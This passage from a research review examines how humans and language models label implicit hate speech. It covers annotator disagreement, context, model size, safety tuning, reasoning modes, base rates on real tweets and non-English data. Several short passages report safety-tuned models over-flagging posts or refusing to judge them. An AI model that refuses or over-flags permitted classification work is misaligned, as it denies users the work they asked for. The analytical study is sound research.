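| What the workers saw | Mean score | Votes for "hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet alone | −0.41 | 30% |
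| The tweet and the dataset's implied statement | +0.29 | 65% |
| The tweet and ChatGPT's explanation | −0.52 | 24% |

When the workers saw only the tweet, they tended to agree with ChatGPT. Showing them the dataset's implied statement reversed the result, which is strong evidence that an explanation can sway a rater.

It is less certain that ChatGPT's own explanations had an effect. Huang and colleagues call the fall from −0.41 to −0.52 highly significant, with a t-statistic of −13.75. With 159 tweets, a gap that small can't produce a t-statistic that large, because averages of three votes vary too much from tweet to tweet. The t-statistic fits the gap between the two kinds of explanation (+0.29 and −0.52) much better.

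In a separate test on 100 tweets, workers rated ChatGPT's explanations as clearer than the dataset's implied statements (5.39 versus 4.68 out of 7) and about equally informative. Huang and colleagues warn that such clear explanations could mislead people when ChatGPT is wrong.

The implied statements aren't neutral evidence either. ElSherief and colleagues told the people who wrote them that each tweet was already classed as implicit hate, so the writers had to find a hostile meaning. A worker who changes their judgement after reading an implied statement has learned one possible reading of the tweet, but not whether it is correct.

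Huang and colleagues included no harmless tweets, so the 80% measures only recall. They also didn't ask the workers about the 636 tweets that ChatGPT had called hateful. If workers who saw only the text would also have doubted that many of those were hateful, their low ratings of the other 159 would reflect a stricter standard for hate in general rather than agreement with ChatGPT.

### Why lay readers may be wrong

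Lay readers can agree with a model because both have missed the same reference. A worker who hasn't heard of Identity Evropa may read a tweet that mentions it as a question about political labels, and #WPWW is just a string of letters to someone who doesn't know what it means. But the experts who worked on Latent Hatred, who had trained over several sessions, classed the tweets in its final implicit set as hateful.

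Instructions may also explain part of the difference. ElSherief and colleagues and Huang and colleagues recruited crowdworkers from the same platform with the same approval requirements. But ElSherief and colleagues had their workers read a long definition with examples and pass a test on it, while Huang and colleagues describe no such training.

In another dataset, experts who reviewed a sample of conflicts between human and GPT-4 labels sided with the human labels more often. Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and Bölöni, in *Transfer Learning and Lexicon-Based Approaches for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, had GPT-4 label 8,282 posts that people had already labelled, and the labels conflicted on 2,750. Two experts judged 200 of these, 100 that only the people had called implicit hate and 100 that only GPT-4 had. One expert agreed with the human label 59% of the time and the other 60.5%, and the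 kappa between the two experts was 0.64.

The experts therefore agreed with GPT-4 in about 40% of the conflicts. If that rate held for all 2,750, and the labels were right wherever GPT-4 agreed with them, GPT-4's accuracy would rise from 67% to about 80%. Under the same assumptions, the original labels would be about 87% accurate. Many of GPT-4's apparent errors would then be mistakes in the labels, but GPT-4 would still be less accurate than the original annotators.

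Some conflicts came from different definitions. The dataset counts attacks on individuals as hate speech, but GPT-4 tended not to. Other posts, such as "She wishes it was Hispanic", are impossible to judge without knowing who wrote them or what they refer to.

Agreement is higher on some other material. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of anti-immigrant content on TikTok, an expert who hadn't seen the crowd's labels agreed with the majority on 88.3% of 120 items (kappa 0.73). The expert and the crowd differed more over whether an item was hostile than over whether it referred to immigrants. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini matched human labels on 86.4% of 7,838 machine-written texts. Most of the disagreements were over 748 texts that only the model flagged, while another 270 were texts that people called hateful and the model called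 harmless. Neither test is limited to implicit hate, so agreement on a set like Latent Hatred would probably be lower.

### Annotators' identities and beliefs

Disagreement between annotators is partly predictable from their views. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 short posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", were hostile to black people but contained no slurs. The table shows how strongly each trait correlated with rating those five posts as racist, where 1 or −1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

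| Trait | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.53 |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |
| Altruism | 0.44 |

Raters' racist beliefs alone account for about a third of the variation between them (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Women gave higher ratings than men, by about a third of a standard deviation. Race mattered less: Black participants rated the posts as slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups didn't differ significantly on whether the posts were racist.

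In two of the five posts, the writers ask why there is no white history month and say they get no government benefits "just for being white". Both posts would fit white grievance, the largest category in Latent Hatred, so a different group of workers could easily have reversed many of the two-to-one votes there. Still, both racial groups' average ratings were well above the middle of the scale, and much of the disagreement may have been over how offensive the posts were, not whether they were offensive.

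The effect was weaker in a second study by Sap and colleagues, which was closer to ordinary dataset labelling. In that study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post received six ratings. People with more racist beliefs again gave lower ratings to posts hostile to black people. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) finds that religious people, people with only a high school degree, and gay people tend to see more hate than other annotators do.

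Huang and colleagues collected no demographic information about their workers, so we cannot tell whether the workers who sided with ChatGPT were typical readers or whether members of the targeted groups would have agreed.

### Labels with and without context

A label can also change when the same kind of annotator sees more of the conversation. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had crowdworkers label 8,018 tweets twice, first with the earlier tweets in the thread and then, about three months later, without them. Each time, three workers from the same pool judged each tweet. The workers labelled 18% of the tweets abusive without the earlier tweets and 10% with them.

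In one example, a user sarcastically writes, "Those damn victims...they're the worst!" in reply to news of a university trustee who was running out of sympathy for victims of sexual abuse. Without that context, the comment looks cruel.

Most of the change seems to involve swearing, which friends often use without hostility. The association between profanity and the abusive label, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.77 to 0.39 once workers could see the thread. Latent Hatred contains few swear words, so the result may not apply to it. Menini and colleagues also mention an earlier study of 250 comments on Wikipedia talk pages, in which context made comments seem more toxic.

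Context could easily turn text that seems harmless on its own into implicit hate, as with the headline "three Muslims convicted". A prompted model that sees only the headline and calls it harmless has given a reasonable answer.

### What a classifier learns from the labels

These disputes suggest another reason why trained classifiers beat prompted models on Latent Hatred. The dataset follows its own labelling convention, in which praise of Hitler or a bare crime headline can count as hate. A classifier learns this convention from its training labels, while a zero-shot model is marked wrong where its criteria for hate differ from the annotators', even if it interprets the tweet correctly.

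The crowdworkers saw only the text of each tweet, which weakens one version of this argument, that the labels also reflect knowledge of the author. ElSherief and colleagues knew that every tweet came from the timeline of a hate group's account, and they read the Disney tweet in that light. The crowdworkers didn't have this information, and a prompted model doesn't either. The crowdworkers' instructions, with the Atwater quotation and the tweet about Hitler's "immortal words", would still have encouraged them to look for hidden hostility, and most prompts don't give a model that encouragement.

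A trained classifier may still learn the writing habits of individual authors. The tweets come from the timelines of only 24 accounts, and ElSherief and colleagues don't report confining each account's tweets to either the training set or the test set. If the same accounts appear in both, a classifier could learn that a certain hashtag or turn of phrase usually goes with a hateful label, without learning to detect what the tweet implies.

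Brook and Markov suggest that training helps a classifier learn a dataset's annotation conventions, and several results fit this idea. Classifiers trained on Latent Hatred mostly do much worse on other datasets, and large fine-tuned models score about the same as small ones. Showing Qwen2.5 similar tweets with their labels reduced its false alarms without improving its recall. None of these results is direct proof, and classifiers could also transfer badly because they have learned about the hate groups of 2015 to 2017 rather than other kinds of hate.

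A classifier can benefit from how the ISHate dataset was built. All of its harmless posts come from three of the seven sources, so every post from the other four, including Latent Hatred, is hateful. A classifier that recognised the style of those four would label their posts correctly without understanding them. In *Revisiting Implicitly Abusive Language Detection*, Jaremko, Gromann and Wiegand (2025) found that prompted models did much worse on ISHate than trained classifiers had. They suspect that the classifiers had learned such patterns. They also found odd labels, such as a harmless label on the post "88 In the end is victory", where 88 is a neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler".

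Jaremko and colleagues got very different results on three datasets. To remove easy clues, the datasets' creators had paired abusive sentences with harmless ones of similar structure and meaning. The first dataset covers generalisations about gay people, Jews, Muslims and women, such as "Muslims dislike peace". The second covers veiled insults, such as "You are truly the best at doing nothing", and the third covers comparisons, such as "You are as smart as a Neanderthal". The prompted models received no examples and had to say whether each sentence was offensive. The table shows macro F1.

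| | Identity groups | Veiled insults | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human annotator | 81.8 | 78.3 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4 | 81.3 | 76.2 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3 | 79.4 | 71.6 | 69.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.9 | 59.8 | 58.9 |
| Best earlier trained classifier | 77.7 | 75.6 | 72.9 |

GPT-4 beat the trained classifiers on all three datasets, even though those classifiers used hand-marked linguistic features. It also came within about 2 points of a single annotator's score, which was measured by comparing that person's labels with the majority vote of five annotators. The vote included the annotator's own label, which raises the human score a little.

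These datasets contain only 1,000 to 2,221 sentences, compared with 19,133 tweets in Latent Hatred, so the classifiers' lower scores could come from a lack of training data as well as from the lack of easy clues. The sentences are also simpler than most tweets, and only the first dataset is about protected groups.

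## Larger models, instruction tuning, reasoning modes and real posts

GPT-4's macro F1 was 16 to 17 points higher than GPT-3.5's on the three datasets Jaremko and colleagues used. The two models differ in more than size, so the gain could also come from better training data or tuning. Separating these causes requires changing one factor at a time, which few studies of implicit hate have done.

### Model size

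Comparing two sizes of the same model is the best available test of the effect of model size. In 2024, Llama 3 70B scored 36 points higher than Llama 3 8B on Latent Hatred zero-shot, but only 4 points higher when Kim and colleagues put two labelled posts in the prompt. Most of the zero-shot gap probably came from refusals or malformed answers, which two examples can fix.

The 2026 Safety-Flag benchmark measures false alarms as well as missed hate. On its ToxiGen posts, Qwen2.5 32B caught far more hate than the 7B version but raised a few more false alarms. Its accuracy was 88%, compared with 80% for the smaller model, though with only 200 posts, some of that gap could be chance.

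Size may also affect how well a model explains its verdict. Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, prompted seven models zero-shot, including Google's Gemma at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They used six datasets, one of them Latent Hatred, and graded each explanation on four points:

- whether it states a verdict
- how much the model's probability of hate changes when the words it quotes are removed
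- whether it names a protected group
- whether the verdict fits the other evidence

On two datasets of mostly explicit hate, the smallest Gemma was competitive on accuracy, but its explanations often quoted irrelevant words or didn't connect the quotations to the label. Gemma 9B's explanations scored only a little below those of GPT-4o, the best model.

The published grading formula has a flaw that complicates comparisons between models. Explanations of "hateful" verdicts can score up to 1, but those of "not hateful" verdicts only up to 0.75. A model that flags more posts could therefore get a higher average without explaining its verdicts any better.

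Model size is a poor predictor of accuracy across different families. When Wang and colleagues swapped the language model inside their system, Gemini 2.5 was less accurate than GPT-4 on all four datasets (two English and two Chinese) and less accurate than the small Qwen2.5 7B on three of them. These August 2026 results may partly reflect prompts that suit some models better than others.

### Instruction tuning and safety training

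A direct test would run the same model on the same posts before and after its developers tuned it. None of the studies discussed here does this for implicit hate. An untuned model may not answer the question at all, but researchers could instead compare the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word.

Indirect evidence comes from a 2025 study of abusive language in general, described in the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026). The instruction-tuned models FLAN-T5 and OPT-IML labelled too few posts abusive, while Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5, which were also trained on human feedback, labelled too many. Both patterns held across several datasets and prompts. The study attributes the under-labelling to training data with mostly negative labels and the over-labelling to safety tuning that encourages caution.

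The two groups also differ in their underlying models and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. The comparison also doesn't match all the results on implicit hate. GPT-3.5 missed between 24% and 37% of the hateful tweets in Zhang and colleagues' sample of Latent Hatred and raised no false alarms on ToxiGen.

Even if safety training makes a model flag more posts, that doesn't mean the model has become better or worse at recognising hate. Suppose a model catches 60% of hateful posts and flags 20% of harmless ones, and tuning raises these rates to 80% and 40%. The table shows its scores before and after tuning.

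| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, half of posts hateful | 70% | 70% |
| Hate F1, half of posts hateful | 66.7 | 72.7 |
| Hate F1, 10% of posts hateful | 35.3 | 29.6 |

The same change appears to improve detection on a balanced sample but worsen it on a more realistic one, so a study that reports only F1 or only recall can't show whether safety training helps.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison also has this problem. On the vaguest items in SoftHateBench, the safety model Qwen3Guard 4B flagged 42.1%, while Qwen3 4B, a general-purpose model from the same family, flagged 23.0%. Moderation training may have made Qwen3Guard better at detecting insinuation, or just more likely to flag text in general.

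Safety training lowers scores most clearly by causing refusals. Llama 3 8B, for example, often refused to judge English misogyny in Muti and colleagues' test, and each refusal counted as a miss even though refusing to answer is different from misunderstanding the post. Wang and colleagues note that models may refuse when a comment is obviously malicious, which suggests that refusals could be less of a problem for implicit hate than for explicit hate.

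FLAN-T5, which had no chat training, outscored GPT-3.5 by a wide margin when Ziems and colleagues asked models to name the category of hate and when Roy and colleagues asked them to choose one of three labels. Chat training is evidently not necessary for this kind of task. But FLAN-T5's instruction tuning included many labelling tasks, which could have taught it to use a list of labels as intended without making it better at recognising hate.

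### Reasoning before the verdict

Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, and some let the user turn this mode on or off. None of the studies here has measured the mode's effect on detecting implicit hate by testing the same posts with it on and off.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared thinking on and off for a different task, in which models judged the quality of answers. On reasoning problems, the model was right in both modes 79.9% of the time, only with thinking on 16.6% of the time, and only with thinking off 1.7% of the time. Thinking therefore raised accuracy from about 82% to 96%. On ordinary chat, both modes were right 93.4% of the time, so thinking could add little. Thinking moderately improved judgements about safety.

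By analogy, reasoning should help most with posts that require several inferences, such as the one about bubble tea, and least with posts whose meaning is obvious. The analogy is loose, though, because a reasoning problem usually has one correct answer that a model can work out, while the label on a tweet also depends on what the annotators counted as hate. A model can't deduce, for example, that a dataset labels a bare crime headline as hate.

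Prompting models to reason step by step has had mixed results. Such a prompt helped Gemini 2.5 Flash catch more of the hateful ToxiGen posts, while asking for the hidden reasoning seemed to hurt Llama 3 8B, partly because the model refused to answer or ignored instructions. These prompts also differ from a built-in reasoning mode, which developers train into the model.

Reasoning models are not always better at detecting implicit hate. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20b flagged 10.7% of the vaguest SoftHateBench items, while Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model without a reasoning mode, flagged 42.0%. These figures measure only recall, so Gemma may flag more text of every kind, including harmless text.

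*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* suggests using the faster mode for easy cases and the thinking mode for hard ones. For implicit hate, a platform would first have to identify the hard posts. It could use low confidence scores to find them, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests, a model's confidence was only weakly related to whether it was right about a tweet from Latent Hatred.

### Scores for recent models

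Among the studies discussed here, GPT-5 mini has the highest zero-shot score on Latent Hatred, a macro F1 of 79.6 in 2026. Trained classifiers score about the same, though the samples differ. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 70 in 2025.

Other recent results are worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more than half of the hateful ToxiGen posts when tested zero-shot in January 2026, and GPT-5 mini missed about half of the vaguest soft hate. Research on the Claude 4 family has measured related skills instead, such as how well Sonnet 4.6 locates coded passages in Chinese.

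None of these scores comes from the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 families, so they can't show whether the newest models still have trouble with implicit hate. The weak results of older models aren't a good reason to assume that they do.

### GPT-5.1 on a day of real tweets

Most test sets contain a far higher proportion of hate than an ordinary platform does. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter* (April 2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues instead tested GPT-5.1 on a representative sample. They drew 30,000 tweets at random in each of eight languages from all public tweets posted during 24 hours in September 2022.

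Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral according to Twitter's policy at the time. A tweet that insulted someone without attacking a protected group counted as offensive. The lead researcher then checked every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful. GPT-5.1 received a definition of hate speech and had to answer 1 for hate or 0 for anything else.

GPT-5.1 caught most of the hate (high recall), but most of its flags were wrong according to the labels (very low precision). Tonneau and colleagues conclude that neither GPT-5.1 nor the trained classifiers they tested could moderate the platform without human review.

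Low precision is hard to avoid when hate is this rare. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful in the revised version of the study, down from 0.42% in the first. At the lower rate, a sample of 30,000 contains 87 hateful tweets and 29,913 others. Suppose a model catches 90% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest:

| | 0.29% hateful | 50% hateful |
|---|---|---|
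| Hateful tweets flagged | 78 | 13,500 |
| Other tweets flagged | 299 | 150 |
| Precision | 21% | 99% |
| Hate F1 | 34 | 94 |

This imaginary model would outperform every model tested on Latent Hatred, yet about four in five of its flags on real tweets would be wrong. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about 0.26% of the non-hateful tweets. GPT-5.1's low precision is therefore not evidence that it recognises hate less well than models with high F1 scores on balanced samples.

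The rarity of hateful tweets also makes the measurements less certain. With 87 hateful tweets, a measured recall of 90% could easily be 6 points too high or too low. Labeling mistakes can also distort precision. If all three annotators missed 30 hateful tweets out of 30,000, an error rate of 0.1%, a model that found them would be marked as having made 30 extra false alarms. The annotators' agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.50 overall and 0.42 in English.

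The study doesn't separate implicit from explicit hate, so we can't tell from its results how much of the hate that GPT-5.1 caught or missed was implicit. It does separate violent from non-violent hate, but non-violent hate can also be explicit, as in an openly degrading insult.

Implicit hate may still have lowered the precision. The prompt's definition of hate included "subtle or implicit negativity toward a group", but the annotators followed a policy against inciting violence or directly attacking a protected group, which an insinuation might not break. If GPT-5.1 correctly flagged an insinuation that the annotators considered permissible, the study would have counted a false alarm. Relabelling a sample of the false alarms under the prompt's definition would show how often this happened.

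Tonneau and colleagues used the trained classifiers as published, so the classifiers had no advantage from training on labels in the same dataset. Of these, Google's Perspective API did best in all eight languages. The table shows its average precision, which is precision averaged over different levels of recall. A random ranking would score about 0.003, the share of tweets that are hateful. The last column combines the random sample with a second sample of widely shared tweets.

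| Language | Average precision | Hateful tweets among 45,000 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.31 | 314 |
| Spanish | 0.28 | 199 |
| Portuguese | 0.21 | 97 |
| German | 0.12 | 214 |
| English | 0.11 | 114 |
| Arabic | 0.08 | 162 |
| Indonesian | 0.08 | 84 |
| Turkish | 0.02 | 192 |

High precision is harder to reach when hate is rarer, but that doesn't explain how the languages ranked. The Turkish sample had about twice as many hateful tweets as the Portuguese one, but its average precision was a tenth as high. The amount of training data doesn't fully explain the ranking either, since English scored below four other European languages.

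Tonneau and colleagues inspected the harmless tweets that these classifiers rated as most hateful. Many were profane or aggressive without targeting a protected group, and others quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it. They didn't report the same analysis for GPT-5.1, so its false alarms may have other causes.

The classifiers were more useful for deciding what people should review. About half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2% that a classifier rated highest. In a sample of 30,000 tweets, that 3.2% is 960 tweets, and a moderator who read them would find about 44 hateful ones, or one in 22, compared with about one in 345 when reading at random. GPT-5.1 gave only a yes or no in this test, so moderators can't use its answers to rank tweets in the same way.

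### Other languages as a test of cultural knowledge

If models miss implicit hate because they lack cultural knowledge, they should do worse in languages with less training text, and a model trained on more text from a culture should be better at detecting implicit hate in that culture. However, a model can also do badly in another language because it is weak in that language generally or because the dataset has different labelling rules.

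Wang and colleagues' August 2026 experiments on two Chinese datasets seem to support the idea. The table shows their system's accuracy with different language models.

| Model in the system | State ToxiCN | ProsCons |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.7 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4 | 70.0 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.2 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.4 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.0 | 74.2 |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, beat GPT-4 by 5 and 10 points on Chinese data, but GPT-4 led by about 6 points on the two English datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to each model's strength in its own language.

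The design of the system is another possible cause. DeepSeek was its default model for Chinese and GPT-4 its default for English, so the prompts may have suited those models better in those languages. GPT-4 was slightly more accurate on both Chinese datasets with an ordinary prompt than inside the system, although the differences were well within the variation between runs. Qwen2.5 7B, which is also Chinese, didn't beat GPT-4, but it is a small model.

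One of the system's errors had little to do with Chinese culture. It missed a comment that attributed a woman's quick promotion to her skill at communicating with male bosses, though readers in many countries would be familiar with the insinuation that she slept her way to it. The system did catch a comment that praised the skilled movements of a "cotton picker", an insult that requires some knowledge of American slavery to recognize.

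Coded language in online reviews can be used to test models without disputes over what counts as hate. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) had models identify several kinds of code in Chinese reviews, including ambiguous homophones, or words that sound like the intended ones. On these, GPT-5 mini had an F1 of 63 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 59, compared with 30 for Qwen2.5 7B and 26 for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen was only slightly ahead of Llama despite coming from a Chinese developer. The models differ in age and training as well as size, so the gap between the two commercial models and the other two can't be attributed to size alone.

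#### Chinese and English parsing

In *SPAR-Hate*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models on a harder task that covered hate speech in general. For each attack in a post, a model had to extract the target and the attacking words and decide whether the attack was hateful. The table shows average scores.

| Model and method | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, zero-shot | 29.8 | 29.6 |
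| GPT-5.4, zero-shot | 28.1 | 21.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro, zero-shot | 22.8 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3 14B in the SPAR system | 32.8 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3.5 35B in the SPAR system | 32.6 | 38.2 |

GPT-5.4 scored below the much smaller Qwen3 14B in both languages, but this is weak evidence that it understands hate less well, because many of the measures require a model to select exactly the same words as the annotators. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 62.1 on finding the attacking words in Chinese when partial overlap counted, but 18.9 when the match had to be exact.

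Labelled examples raised GPT-5.4's average score on Chinese from 28.1 to 37.6 and DeepSeek's from 22.8 to 36.2. The SPAR system, which splits a post into parts and examines each from three points of view, scored only 0.5 points higher than labelled examples with GPT-5.4 and 3.3 points higher with DeepSeek.

One of the three points of view is a "cultural bystander" who knows local slang. For Chinese, the system gives this role definitions from an 829-term glossary, but only about 10% of the text segments matched a term. Most of any gain on Chinese must therefore have come from something other than these definitions.

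Lyu and colleagues also ran a control missing from the earlier experiment with a Gemini adviser, replacing the three roles with three runs of the same general prompt. The roles scored higher on every English measure and on exact matches for whole attacks in Chinese, so the extra model calls alone don't explain the gain. When partial overlap counted in Chinese, the roles helped GPT-5.4 and Qwen3 14B but not DeepSeek.

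#### Urdu, Persian and Turkish

*Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, August 2026) had five models label Urdu posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then label English translations of the same posts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 16% to 18% of the posts differently in translation. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 27% and Qwen2.5 7B for 32%.

The researchers use "missed in Urdu" for posts that a model labelled normal in Urdu but hateful or offensive in English. These made up 2.4% of the posts for GPT-4o and 9.9% for Qwen2.5. The researchers argue that the models understood these posts but applied their safety standards less consistently.

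The test measures consistency, not accuracy, so some of the "missed" posts could be harmless posts that the model wrongly flagged in English. A translation can also make a post sound harsher or milder. In the main test, each model translated the posts itself. Kara-Isitt and colleagues then repeated the test on 125 posts using Google Translate and the open model NLLB-200 instead. The table shows how many labels changed.

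| Model | Own translation | Google Translate | NLLB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 12.0% | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.6% | 12.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.8% | 15.2% | 24.0% |

The choice of translator mattered more than the choice among these three models, so the results don't show how much of the inconsistency comes from weaker knowledge of Urdu or Pakistani culture. The datasets also cover hate and abuse in general rather than implicit hate specifically. Kara-Isitt and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a language model beat BERT on both explicit and implicit hate in Urdu, so trained classifiers don't always do better in less studied languages.

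In an older comparison from 2024, on hate speech in general, ChatGPT was 65.8% accurate on Turkish posts and BERT was 82.2% accurate. BERT has to learn from labelled posts before it can classify anything, so the gap could reflect that training as much as ChatGPT's knowledge of Turkish.

*ParsHate*, the 2026 study of Persian, is more informative because it scores implicit hate separately. GPT-5 did well on explicit hate and very badly on implicit hate, so poor Persian can't explain the drop. Missing cultural knowledge might explain it, but Llama 3 did just as badly on implicit hate after fine-tuning on labelled Persian tweets.
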